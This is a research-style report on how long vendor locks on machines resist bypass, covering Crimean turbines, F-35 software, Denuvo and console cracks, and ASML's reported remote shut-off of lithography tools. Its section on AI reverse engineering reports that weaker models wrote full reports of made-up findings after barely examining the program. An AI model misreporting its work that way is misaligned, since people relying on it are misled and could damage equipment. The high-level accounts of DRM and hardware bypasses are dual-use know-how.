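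Some of the delay in those 15 months would have occurred even with Siemens engineers on site, because builders were still working on the stations. When Technopromexport asked to postpone the second units from the autumn of 2018 to March, it blamed the supply of key equipment, its subcontractors and infrastructure, according to The Moscow Times' *Crimea Power Stations in Sanctions Row Could Face New Delay* (2018). The company could hardly have blamed the lack of Siemens's help, because Russia's official position was that the turbines were not from Siemens. The energy ministry called them modernised machines, the work of Russian specialists. For the same reason, Russia never had to explain how its engineers dealt with the control software. They could have copied the configuration of a turbine that was already running, or fitted a different control system.

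The work was probably quicker because Russia already had similar turbines. One specialist told Reuters that Russian power stations had previously started 18 of the same model, so some people there had at least seen it done. A person close to the project said recruiters were already looking for them. ROTEK, a Russian service company, was maintaining 13 similar machines. An engineer with a question about the Crimean turbines could in principle examine a working one, as Dragon Sector later did with the Polish trains.

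### Whether Siemens had a lock to use

Nobody has described an activation key or a remote stop command in the Crimean turbines, and Siemens's behaviour suggests that it had neither. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Siemens says all four 'Taman' turbines illegally shipped to Crimea*, the company pursued criminal charges against the people responsible at Technopromexport, sought court orders to have the equipment returned and offered to buy it back. Siemens had strong reason to switch the turbines off if it could, because its reputation was at stake and its home government was angry. The turbines were also new and had never run, so Siemens had no working connection to disable them through.

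The main obstacles were therefore a lack of expertise and software that outsiders did not fully understand. That makes Crimea a poor test of how long a vendor lock lasts, but better evidence of the work needed to get a machine producing after engineers have bypassed the lock. A little over three months passed between the first successful test and the first sale of power, and another five before all four turbines were working. A lithography tool would probably need more adjustment, because turbine operators can measure temperature, speed and power output directly, while lithography engineers have to wait for test wafers.

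Siemens insiders may have helped Russia get the turbines. German prosecutors charged four Germans and a Swiss-French citizen in 2024, and in March 2025 a Hamburg court decided to try two former Siemens executives on charges of helping to export the turbines to Crimea, as The Edge Malaysia's *Two ex-Siemens execs to be tried in Germany over Russia sanctions violations* (2025) reported. The charges concern the export, and there is no public evidence that anyone from Siemens helped with the start-up. If the prosecutors are right, however, some of Siemens's staff cooperated even though the company refused to.

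Ukraine's ministry for the occupied territories claimed that the start-up had gone badly. It said satellite images from November 3, 2018 showed heat damage to the roof of the main building at Simferopol, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *SIEMENS gas turbines cause accident at TPP in Crimea*. The ministry had an interest in reporting an accident, but in doing so it also conceded that Russia had been starting the turbines, which Ukraine had no interest in exaggerating.

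The stations also had to keep running without Siemens. Specialists told Reuters that the blades need replacing every three or four years, which put the first replacement around 2022. Global Energy Monitor still listed the Simferopol plant as operating in December 2023, with a third unit announced for 2027, so the plant appears to have run past the normal life of its original blades. The operators may have bought new blades through intermediaries, had copies made, or kept using the old ones.

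### Russian power stations after 2022

When Siemens left Russia altogether after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many more turbines lost their manufacturer's support. These machines were already running, and there is no sign that Siemens disabled them when it left. Their owners had to keep them from wearing out rather than get them started, as with the older machine tools in Russian arms plants.

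The Russian companies that took over say they are coping. Most of their claims reach the public through the Russian news site www1.ru, which repeats company announcements without much sign of checking them. A firm called STGT told the site that it was servicing 34 large gas turbines in Russia and Belarus, up from 31 in 2021, and had carried out nine major turbine inspections in 2025 (www1.ru, *Russia has mastered its F-class turbine blades*, 2026). www1.ru (2026) reported in June that the Nyagan power station, which has three large Siemens turbines, had signed STGT for another six years. The contract covers three major inspections, repairs to the automation systems and three new sets of blades. A Rosatom subsidiary said it had replaced foreign maintenance "100%" (www1.ru, *General Electric and Siemens gas turbine repair mastered at Rosatom*, 2026). Its examples of the work include inspecting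 the inside of a turbine with a camera, which is much easier than making a part for one.

STGT maintained 31 turbines before the invasion, so it began with trained staff, as the DMG Mori factory in Ulyanovsk did after the Russian state took it over. Parts seem to have been a harder problem than staff. In 2024 a company called AMCOR was ready to open a plant for restoring Western turbines but could not get foundries in Kazan to work with it on new products, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Ammonia has Hitachi, Alabuga — GE*. The announcements about Russian-made blades came in spring 2026, about four years after the invasion. Even then, the Ural Turbine Plant, which makes blades for a smaller Siemens model, was getting scarce components from a company in what www1.ru (2026) called friendly countries.

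If that date is roughly right, Russia needed about four years to make one of the most demanding parts of a machine it already knew how to service. It could wait that long because a set of turbine blades lasts for years and engineers can restore worn ones. STGT says it has restored about 4,500 components in its own workshop. Owners of lithography tools would need to know which parts wear out first and whether anyone outside the vendor's supply chain can restore them.

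These announcements include no reports of turbines that failed or power stations that had to reduce their output. A service company looking for customers would leave those out, and the Russian government has reason to want sanctions to look harmless. The numbers are therefore better evidence of what Russian firms attempt than of how well the turbines run.

### Comparing the records

| Case | Main obstacle | Time until the machines worked | Who supplied the evidence |
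|---|---|---|---|
| Melitopol harvesters, 2022 | A remote lock | Unknown; still locked after some weeks | An unnamed local contact, the dealer and one manufacturer |
| Crimean turbines, 2017–2019 | Missing expertise and unfamiliar control software | About 12 months to a first test, 15 to first power, 20 to full capacity | Reuters, Russian officials, Siemens and Ukrainian officials |
| Siemens turbines in Russia after 2022 | Missing parts | No shutdown reported; Russian-made blades after about four years | Mostly the companies doing the work |

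These cases can't tell us how long a lock lasts, because nobody knows the outcome of the lock in Melitopol, and there was probably no lock in Crimea, where the outcome is clear. The Russian turbines show how owners manage after a vendor leaves without disabling anything. A chip factory would be in the same position if its supplier only stopped servicing its tools.

The Russian troops in Melitopol also acted more like thieves with a few hired consultants than like a determined state. CNN's contact described rival groups of troops, some arriving at the dealership in the morning and others in the evening. Nothing indicates that a ministry wanted the harvesters running or assigned engineers to them. In Crimea, by contrast, the president had promised a reliable power supply and a state corporation was responsible for delivering it. Crimea is therefore the better guide to what a government can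 do when it cares about the result.

Ukrainian sources have reason to present the looters as helpless, and vendors have reason to present their machines as useless without vendor support. Russian officials and companies, by contrast, want to show that they can do without Western suppliers, so they would prefer to report short restoration times and no failures. A power station is easier to check than a harvester on a distant farm, because thousands of customers notice when the electricity stops. The Crimean dates are therefore probably accurate to within a month or two, even though Russia never admitted whose turbines it was running.

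### The Dutch remarks on the F-35

Governments on good terms with a vendor's country have begun to ask what would happen if relations worsened. The most discussed example is the F-35, an American fighter made by Lockheed Martin and the only fighter the Netherlands now has. In March 2025 a spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt said an American "kill switch" in the jet was more than a rumour. A member of the Dutch parliament asked the government whether this was true.

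Gijs Tuinman, then state secretary for defence, replied that his ministry knew of no such switch and that the American office running the F-35 programme had expressly denied that one existed. His answers are in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Nordkamp (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister van Defensie* (2025), a record of the lower house. He said the Netherlands could use its American weapons as it wished, but that a block on spare parts would affect their use. He also acknowledged that the ministry did not have the source code for every weapon and in many cases lacked the technical knowledge to maintain the software itself.

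Eleven months later, Tuinman sounded more confident. Asked on a Dutch radio podcast about changing the jet's software without American consent, he said that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone" and declined to say more. Trevithick's *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* (2026) noted that Tuinman might have been speaking figuratively about something that could be done if necessary. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) called the claim impossible to verify from outside.

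The two statements are compatible. Dragon Sector unlocked the Polish trains without source code, so lacking it doesn't rule out a bypass. But Tuinman was talking about installing upgrades after an American cut-off, and someone would have to write them. A ministry that often lacks the knowledge to maintain the existing software would find writing upgrades much harder than getting past a signature check.

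His successor, Derk Boswijk, would not repeat the claim. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FVD) aan de Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), a member asked whether a jailbreak was technically possible, whether the purchase contracts allowed it and whether the government would do it. On March 17, 2026, Boswijk gave one answer to all three questions, saying that the remark had concerned a very unlikely and undesirable situation and that Tuinman had not argued for breaking the F-35 agreements. When other members asked how it would affect the country if the United States stopped supplying parts and maintenance, he declined to speculate, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Boon en Wilders* (2026). His answers don't show whether Dutch engineers had a bypass ready, because a government that wants to stay on good terms with its supplier would answer this way in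 either case.

Outside experts were sceptical for different reasons. Ken Munro, of the security company Pen Test Partners, pointed out that researchers can buy an iPhone but not an F-35, so any flaws in the jet are unlikely to become public. TechSpot, which relayed his comments, added that the software is encrypted and reportedly exceeds eight million lines of code. An air force that owns the jets can examine them but would keep its findings secret, so the absence of published flaws is no evidence of a strong lock. The same is true of lithography tools, which hobbyists can't buy either.

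Trevithick thought the software lock was the smaller problem. F-35s receive their updates through an American-run network, which also supplies the data pilots use to plan routes around enemy air defences. A country that broke the lock would still have to produce that data itself. The jets also depend on an American-centred supply chain for maintenance, and he expected them to be grounded quickly without it, though he didn't say how quickly. When a member of parliament asked in 2025 how long Dutch stocks would last if supplies were interrupted, Tuinman said they were sized to keep the forces ready but gave no period. Those stocks may not be fully under Dutch control. 1848.nl's *Schriftelijke reactie op het nieuwsbericht ‘Problemen voor de F-35’* (2026) reproduces a letter of November 3, 2026 in which the government told parliament that the programme uses a global pool of spare parts.

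Nobody has tested either view by flying an F-35 after a cut-off, but Israel has prepared for one. According to Trevithick, it negotiated the right to install its own software on its F-35s, operate them outside the American network and carry out even the heaviest maintenance itself. It got these rights by agreement while relations were good, and needed no bypass. A government that thought it might leave an AI agreement could ask for similar terms when it bought its scanners, such as local stocks of parts and service training for its own engineers. The vendor might refuse, but if it agreed, the country could shorten a later outage considerably, even before anyone tried to bypass the lock.

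## Measured lifetimes of software protection

Only two of the industrial locks, those on Deere's displays and the Newag trains, have known lifetimes, and these are approximate and too few to show how much lifetimes vary. Video games and consoles provide more data. Companies publish their release dates, and people who break the protection usually announce it, so the time from release to the announced break is easy to calculate.

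The best-studied example is Denuvo, a product that publishers add to PC games to prevent copying. Denuvo ties each copy to one computer by checking the computer's hardware, contacts an activation server from time to time, and scrambles parts of the program to make the checks hard to find. It works much like an activation key that the vendor has to renew.

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, analysed 86 Denuvo-protected games published on Steam, an online shop for PC games, from September 2014 to the end of 2022, according to heise online's *Games*. Mein-MMO's *“20 Percent”* reports that three quarters of the games were still uncracked after about seven weeks and half after five months, while only a quarter lasted much more than a year. Volckmann found no feature of a game, such as its price or ratings, that predicted how soon crackers (people who remove copy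 protection) would break it. As TechSpot summarised the study, the chance of a quick crack looked random as long as crackers were interested in the game.

These figures imply that the risk of being cracked declined with age. An uncracked game had roughly a 4 percent chance of being cracked each week during its first seven weeks, just under 3 percent from then until it was five months old, and about 2 percent for the rest of its first year. Perhaps the easier games were cracked first, or crackers lost interest in older ones.

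These figures count from a game's release, which may be long before anyone begins serious work on cracking it, so the lock's true lifetime may be shorter. But crackers also use what they learned from earlier Denuvo games, and the figures leave out that preparation.

Volckmann found that a crack in the first two weeks costs a publisher about 20 percent of a game's total revenue, while a crack after twelve weeks costs almost nothing. Denuvo therefore only has to hold for about three months to be worth buying, and it did so for most of the games. A vendor that wanted to keep a lithography tool disabled for years would need a much stronger lock.

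### Locks that nobody has broken yet

Press accounts of the study do not give the share of games that nobody cracked. Any such games have no lock lifetime to average, and leaving them out makes locks look weaker than they are.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use survival analysis, which counts each patient for as long as the researchers observed them. For locks, the survival function S(t) is the share still unbroken after time t. In Volckmann's sample, S(7 weeks) was about 0.75 and S(5 months) was about 0.5.

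Suppose researchers follow ten locks for two years. Attackers break five, after 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 months. Vendors withdraw two unbroken locks, one after 3 months and one after 8. The other three are still unbroken after two years.

Somebody who looked only at the five broken locks would find an average lifetime of 4.6 months and a median of 4. To include the others, the researchers go through the bypasses in order. At each one they count the locks still under observation just before it, n, and the locks broken at that moment, d, and multiply the previous share by 1 − d/n:

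S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every bypass up to time t

| Month of bypass | Locks under observation just before | Calculation | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 × 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.90 × 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 7 (one withdrawn in month 3) | 0.80 × 6/7 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.69 × 5/6 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 4 (one withdrawn in month 8) | 0.57 × 3/4 | 0.43 |

The median lifetime is 10 months, not 4, because that is when S(t) first drops to one half or below. The published attacks on tractors and trains have the same bias as the four-month figure, because people give talks about the locks they broke. Counting the two withdrawn locks as having held for the full two years would be the opposite mistake, and would put S(24 months) at 0.50 instead of 0.43.

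Ubisoft, EA and other large publishers often use Denuvo only for the launch period and remove it some months later, according to TechSpot. The calculation assumes that a removed lock would have resisted cracking as well as the locks that stayed in place. That is reasonable when a publisher removes Denuvo to stop paying for it, but not when it does so because it expects a crack.

In *Denuvo DRM cracks seem to be happening faster and faster* (2019), PC Gamer expected nobody to crack *Mortal Kombat 11* or *The Division 2*, because both depend so heavily on online services that a crack would be difficult or pointless. Deere's customised controller files gave its dealers a similar advantage, because a farmer could not get them out of the tractor. In the same PC Gamer list, *Rage 2* and *Devil May Cry 5* lasted zero days because a version of the program without Denuvo had leaked online, so those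 figures do not measure the strength of the lock.

### How Denuvo's protection collapsed

An average over eight years also hides large swings. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, crackers took about a month to break the first version in 2014, but an improved version lasted about a year and a half. By October 2017 they were breaking it within a day of release (Schneier 2017, *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*). After another upgrade, protection lasted longer in 2018, including 36 days for *Assassin's Creed: Odyssey* and 63 for *FIFA 19*, but in early 2019 it lasted only four days for *Metro Exodus* and six for *Resident Evil 2*.

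From 2020 to 2025, the vast majority of games protected by Denuvo stayed uncracked. Tom's Hardware attributes this partly to a shortage of attackers, since apparently only two people were trying to crack Denuvo. The work takes skill, patience and a lot of free time, and hardly anybody pays for it.

This long quiet period is hard to reconcile with Volckmann's sample, in which three quarters of the games were cracked within little more than a year. One explanation may be that most of his 86 games date from before 2020. The percentages in the press may also cover only games that were eventually cracked, and so understate how long Denuvo lasted, as the four-month median did.

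The quiet period ended in December 2025, when a group called MKDev published a new kind of bypass. It uses a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system, to intercept Denuvo's checks and return the answers a genuine copy would give. Others quickly applied the idea to new games. The protection on *Resident Evil: Requiem* lasted one hour in 2026, and *Crimson Desert* was bypassed on its release day. By April 26, every game that relied on Denuvo alone had been bypassed, apart from virtual-reality titles, according to a forum tally relayed by GamingOnLinux (2026). Nobody audited that tally, but TechSpot also described tens of new bypasses a day.

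Conventional cracking, the older method, also got faster. It removes the checks from the game itself, and many players prefer it because a hypervisor bypass requires them to switch off much of Windows's security. The leading cracker, voices38, broke *Doom: The Dark Ages*, the first Denuvo game from 2025 to be cracked this way, according to OpenCritic's *For The First Time, A Denuvo Game From 2025 Has Been Cracked*. The first conventional crack of a 2026 game took just over a month (Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo's Anti-Piracy Era Coming to an End*). By September, voices38 had released five such cracks in one day (Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*).

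Volckmann's survival curve could not have predicted this collapse, because it treats each lock as if it failed independently. The Denuvo games shared a lock design, and one new idea defeated nearly all the locks that were still unbroken in under five months. A country's lithography tools would come from very few vendors, so their locks could also fail together.

Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, has said it is working on a countermeasure. On September 14, 2026, Denuvo also sued voices38 over 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026), and voices38 replied online that everything would continue as normal. A group behind the hypervisor bypasses reportedly shut down later that month after a member raised the risk of legal action (TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38*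 (2026)). Some weeks after filing the suit, Denuvo was still trying to identify voices38 (Wilson, *Denuvo seeks to unmask ‘voices38’ in ongoing DRM‑cracking lawsuit*).

### Consoles with protected chips

Some consoles have gone uncracked far longer than any Denuvo game. A console maker designs the whole machine and can include a hardware root of trust, whereas Denuvo is software running on a computer the attacker controls.

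| Console | Release | Published bypass | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | May 2002 | About 6 months |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 | About 3 years |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | About 13 months |
| Xbox One, 2013 model | November 2013 | March 2026 | About 12 years |

The table simplifies the history, because attackers usually break a console's protection in stages and people disagree about which stage counts. The Switch entry, for example, is for a flaw in the first code that runs when the console starts, but researchers had found lesser weaknesses earlier. The start date also matters. Sony let owners of early PlayStation 3 models install the Linux operating system, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack the console, so few people were probably trying during part of those three years.

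Microsoft took particular care to protect the Xbox One. Tony Chen, one of its security engineers, gave a long talk in 2019 about how his team had done this, according to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026). TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes many failed attempts over more than a decade. Then the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed at a 2026 conference that precisely timed disturbances to the main chip's power supply could make it skip its security checks. The attack gave him full control from the first code the chip runs, and TechSpot called it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences.

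The attack works only on the original 2013 model. The later Xbox One S and One X were unaffected, according to The Daily Perspective's *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Falls After 12 Years* (2026). A survival analysis would count them as locks not yet broken, but a list of broken consoles would omit them.

The lock on Microsoft's first console lasted about six months and the lock on its third about twelve years, which suggests that a vendor can learn to build a much stronger lock. As with Deere's displays, though, an update can't fix the machines already sold, because the code Gaasedelen attacked is in the chip and can't be changed. The lock that lasted twelve years was also part of a design in which one company controlled every important component, which would be unusual in an industrial machine.

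A protected chip makes long-lasting software protection possible but doesn't guarantee it. The protection on portable consoles has sometimes been broken much sooner. Pure Xbox mentions Sony's PSP as a notable victim of hackers while it was still on sale.

### AI systems that read compiled software

Almost all these lifetimes date from when people read compiled software themselves, which was slow. Compiling turns a human-readable program into processor instructions and discards most names and explanations. An attacker then has to work out what the instructions do, a task AI systems have become good at.

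*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine AI models with 48 people who had worked on the same two small programs in an earlier experiment, described in EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025). One program exchanged messages over its own encrypted protocol, and the other stored encrypted files. Each program had seven things to understand, worth one point each. People and models could inspect the code but not run it. Each model tried each program five times.

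| Group | First program: score out of 7 | Time | Second program: score out of 7 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 75 minutes | 5.5 | 47 minutes |
| Three best models | 6.6 to 6.8 | 10.5 minutes | 6.0 to 6.2 | 11 minutes |
| Other six models | 0 to 3.6 | – | 2.0 to 3.4 | – |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the best people, in that the researchers could rule out a deficit of more than one point on either program. The models were about seven times faster on the first program and four times faster on the second, even though the researchers had picked the ten best people for each program by points per minute, which favored quick people. The models' developers have since released stronger ones.

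Two programs are a narrow basis for a general claim, although 39 of the 48 people had moderately or strongly agreed that the programs were representative of real software. Size is a bigger concern, because the strongest models fetched code from all over the program and seldom went back to it, which requires them to hold a great deal at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that between 1.9 and 39.1 percent, depending on the group of programs, would not fit into a working memory of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process). These figures are for the code in its more compact form, and the raw instructions took roughly twice the space. The control software of a large industrial machine could easily be too big for a model to read in one go.

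In most of the runs that scored zero, weaker models also barely looked at the program before writing a full report of made-up findings. An engineer who followed such a report would waste an afternoon if the target were a toy program, but could ruin a scanner.

Defenders can use AI too. The security company Elastic spent a week in April 2026 using AI to write new ways to scramble programs, and found several that worked against Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering* (August 2026) describes tests that the security firm ran after a customer said he believed AI had made such scrambling pointless. After a couple of weeks of testing progressively harder programs, the firm concluded that the customer was wrong, but not entirely. However, new defences protect only the machines that receive them. A vendor can scramble its next release, but a country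 that has copied the firmware from its scanners and refuses updates can still study the old version.

None of these tests involved firmware from an industrial controller, and reading code is only part of the work of breaking such a lock. Dragon Sector took about seven and a half weeks to start the first Polish train. If the team had spent half of that time reading and comparing code, and AI had made this part five times faster, the total would have fallen to about four and a half weeks. The team would still have had to get the software out of the on-board computers and build a working computer from two damaged ones.

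Lifetimes measured before 2025 probably overstate future ones. If AI only doubled the weekly risk that an intact lock would be cracked, the share of Denuvo games surviving five months would drop from 50 to 25 percent, because doubling the risk squares the surviving share. The median lifetime would fall from five months to about nine weeks. AI could matter even more where skilled people are scarce. Denuvo did well between 2020 and 2025 largely because so few people were attacking it, and a team that can run hundreds of AI analysts would not have that limit. The rush of cracks in 2026 is consistent with this, but the hypervisor method explains much of it, and there is no good public evidence of how much AI contributed.

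### Why a lithography tool is a different target

Games and consoles sell in the millions, so attackers can ruin as many as they need, as with smart cards, and hobbyists build on one another's partial successes. The owner of a lithography tool has few machines to risk and little of the vendor's internal documentation. Gaasedelen's kind of attack would be especially unattractive on such a machine, because disturbing a chip's power supply at the wrong moment can damage the chip. Unlike a lithography tool, a cracked game also needs no calibration, so these figures measure only how long the locks lasted.

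If only two people were working on cracking Denuvo for five years, the quiet period of 2020 to 2025 may understate a state's chances against a scanner, since a state could pay a much larger team. The release-day bypasses of 2026 overstate those chances, because crackers had by then practised on Denuvo for more than a decade.

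## What is known about locks on lithography tools

Nobody has published an attack on a lock in a lithography tool, and there is no public record of a vendor disabling such a tool. Almost everything outsiders know about these locks comes from a May 2024 Bloomberg report, which cited unnamed people as saying that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely shut off its EUV tools in Taiwan if China invaded. Many outlets repeated the story, and some added details that Bloomberg had not reported.

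### What Bloomberg reported

The Taipei Times and the Bangkok Post printed Bloomberg's report at length. Two people told Bloomberg that American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. Two others said that when the Dutch government met ASML to discuss the threat, the company reassured officials that it could disable the machines. The Dutch government had also run simulations of an invasion. ASML and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, as did TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that had bought more EUV tools than any other company.

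The sources said very little about how the shut-off works. An EUV tool needs regular servicing and updates, and as part of these ASML can remotely force a shut-off, which "would act as a kill switch". That phrase describes the shut-off's effect and does not establish that ASML built a separate switch, but several outlets wrote as if it had. According to Data Center Dynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines*, ASML had reportedly installed a kill switch in a machine it sold to TSMC, probably during routine servicing. TNW (2024) noted that ASML's software runs to millions of lines and guessed that it was "not unlikely" that one of them contained a kill switch.

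Other details changed too. Techzine's *ASML chip machines can be remotely disabled* applied the claim to High-NA tools, newer EUV machines that ASML had only just begun to deliver. *In case China invades Taiwan*, from heise online, reported that ASML gave its assurance to the American government instead of the Dutch one. The Register was more careful in *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024), saying it was unclear how ASML could disable equipment in a Taiwanese factory. It took Bloomberg to mean a software update applied during maintenance.

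ASML may not need a dedicated switch to stop a machine, because an ordinary update could do it. A country could block such an update by keeping ASML's engineers out, unless the tool also needs regular permission from ASML to keep running. The published wording is consistent with both a tool that needs this permission and one that doesn't.

The Taiwanese plan also depends on a cooperative owner. Bloomberg's sources said that both ASML and TSMC could disable the machines, and TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, had told CNN that a military invasion would leave the factory "non-operable". TSMC's staff could keep a network connection open for ASML or install the disabling update themselves. In a country that had left an AI agreement, the factory's staff would be trying to prevent the shutdown. ASML's assurance therefore shows, at most, that it can turn off a machine whose owner wants it off.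 Bloomberg did not report how long the machines would stay off, or whether ASML had ever tested the shut-off on a working tool.

### Whether the claim covers DUV tools

Bloomberg's sources described only EUV tools, which the Netherlands does not allow ASML to sell to China. China's lithography depends on DUV tools, which it has bought lawfully. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complains that export rules bar sales of advanced DUV tools only to specific Chinese companies. The most capable DUV tools are immersion scanners, which print finer patterns by keeping a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

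ASML (2025) told Dutch television that the machines it sells to Chinese chipmakers are old technology. They are still good enough to worry American officials. The Bangkok Post reported that Huawei's 2023 iPhone rival used chips made with older ASML tools. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) explain in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes seven-nanometre chips with DUV tools by printing several patterns in succession on the same wafer. This costs more, produces more defective chips and becomes less competitive for the finest layers of five-nanometre chips. But a shutdown that affected only EUV tools would leave China with all the scanners it lawfully owns.

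There appears to be no public report that ASML can shut off DUV tools in the same way. It seems technically plausible because, as TNW noted, ASML says on its website that its embedded software controls all its lithography systems. An update that can stop an EUV tool could probably stop a newer DUV tool too, if newer DUV models accept remote updates.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has offered some indirect evidence on the other design, in which permission lapses. *光刻机巨头* ("Lithography giant", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, reports his remarks at an event held by the American outlet Semafor. Fouquet said that if ASML stopped servicing its customers' scanners in China, the machines would not necessarily stop, and ASML would simply lose control of them. If DUV tools needed ASML's permission at short intervals, its withdrawal would stop them. But Fouquet was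 arguing against a ban on servicing, and he would have had little reason to advertise a shutdown to customers who provide about a fifth of ASML's sales. His remarks make a lapsing permission in DUV tools somewhat less likely but have no bearing on whether ASML could send a stop command or a disabling update.

### What ASML controls besides a lock

Even without a lock, a scanner's owner depends on its vendor for much of the machine's upkeep. As a rough indication, TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* puts revenue from ASML's maintenance and field-upgrade business at €2.76 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 30 percent of the company's total.

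| Under the vendor's control | Effect of losing it | Could a software bypass restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Service software and the credentials to use it | Local engineers cannot run some tests, repairs and adjustments | Probably, if a copy of the software is in the factory |
| Updates | Known faults remain, but the machine keeps running | No, though the factory could manage without them for a time |
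| Calibration data and the routines that produce it | Patterns gradually stop lining up | Only the routines; engineers still have to take the measurements |
| Diagnostic data that the factory cannot see | Faults take longer to find | Partly, if the machine stores the data and somebody can interpret it |
| Spare parts | The machine stops when a part fails and no substitute exists | No |
| Specialist engineers | Unusual faults may remain unsolved | No |

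The effects in the table are inferences from how such machines work, because ASML has not published an account of what happens when each kind of support ends.

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous author who reports 30 years of work in semiconductor lithography, claims that ASML's scanners generate a stream of diagnostic data that even the factories running them cannot see, and that ASML uses it to improve its designs. Nobody has confirmed the author's identity or this claim. It is plausible, because a vendor that watches hundreds of similar machines can recognise the early signs of a fault that any one factory has seen once or never. A factory that lost the vendor's support would lose access to that experience too, even if it could read every log on its own scanners.

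Control over the machines varies by customer. Some buy joint service contracts, which let them do part of the routine maintenance and access their machines' systems. TSMC has such a contract, according to the Taipei Times. Its engineers have presumably learned much that a factory relying entirely on ASML would have to work out after being cut off.

Governments also control part of this supply. In October 2024, the Dutch trade minister answered a parliamentary question about press reports that the government might not renew export licences for spare parts for ASML machines already in China (Klever, 2024).

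### Lost permission and lost calibration

A scanner builds a chip by printing dozens of patterns on top of one another. Its lens is imperfect, and its stage (the platform that carries the wafer) doesn't move in exactly straight lines. These errors differ even between scanners of the same model, so engineers measure them on each machine, and the software uses the stored measurements to correct every exposure.

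If the vendor withholds permission, the machine still holds the stored corrections. Once engineers bypass the check, the scanner is in almost the same condition as before the shutdown, and they can start test prints at once. They still need to make some adjustments, because the machine's internal temperatures and pressures will have changed while it stood idle.

If a shutdown also erased the corrections, a scanner with the check bypassed would move and expose wafers but print them badly. Dragon Sector restarted the Polish trains partly by finding which stored values differed between stationary trains and running ones. Comparing scanners would not recover the calibration data, because each scanner needs different corrections. A factory with its own copy of the data could restore it, if the machine allowed this. Otherwise, engineers would have to measure every error again, using the vendor's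 routines or their own.

Even a perfect backup gradually goes out of date because the machine changes. Lenses change slightly as they heat up and age, moving parts wear, and a replacement part never matches the old one exactly. Gilli and colleagues write that small deviations in alignment, contamination, temperature and vibration, among other factors, reduce the share of working chips. Chip factories constantly measure their own wafers and correct small errors without calling the vendor, so drift would not stop production immediately. A factory is most likely to need the vendor for larger corrections, such as those after an engineer replaces a major component.

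Nobody has reported that ASML's shut-off would erase anything. ASML and TSMC would presumably prefer a reversible shutdown, in case an invasion of Taiwan failed or somebody triggered the shut-off by mistake. Governments enforcing an AI agreement would have a harder choice. They could more easily agree to use a reversible shutdown, and could offer to lift it in negotiations, but a country leaving the agreement could also undo it more easily.

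### How long scanners run without the vendor

Bloomberg's sources said that EUV tools need so much upkeep that without ASML's spare parts they "quickly stop working", but didn't say how many weeks or months that would take. The claim is physically plausible, because an EUV tool produces its light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets every second, and tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light. ASML confirmed to The Register only that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance, as does most machinery in a chip factory.

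DUV tools use a simpler light source, a gas laser, although its parts also wear out. According to Guancha, Fouquet guaranteed that as soon as ASML stopped servicing the scanners in Chinese factories, somebody else would service them under another brand. He said this had already happened to some of ASML's peers, and that the factories kept running normally after those companies stopped servicing their machines.

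He did not name those companies or factories. American toolmakers are the most likely candidates, because the United States restricts servicing in China and the Netherlands does not, according to Bits&Chips' *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*. But American companies mostly make machines for other steps in chipmaking, such as depositing and etching layers of material. If Chinese engineers can keep an etching machine running without its maker, they can maintain complicated equipment, but that is weak evidence that they could do the same with a scanner, which has to position each pattern far more precisely. Machines described as "running normally" may also be producing fewer chips or more defective ones.

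AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV* takes the more cautious view that the performance of China's DUV tools would decline over time without servicing. This is compatible with Fouquet's account, since a factory can keep a scanner running for years while using it for less and less demanding work. It could print the finest layers on its best machines and the coarse layers on the others. There appears to be no published estimate of how long either kind of scanner can keep printing good chips without vendor support, and no detailed public record of ASML withdrawing service from a Chinese factory.

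Russia provides a rough comparison for the least advanced machines. In September 2024 members of the Dutch parliament asked the trade and foreign ministers, Klever and Veldkamp (2024), about a news report that Russians were making chips for weapons with old ASML machines. If the report was right, Russia was keeping at least some scanners working despite sanctions. Machines of that age print much coarser patterns than immersion scanners and tolerate larger errors, and their parts are easier to find because there is a second-hand market.

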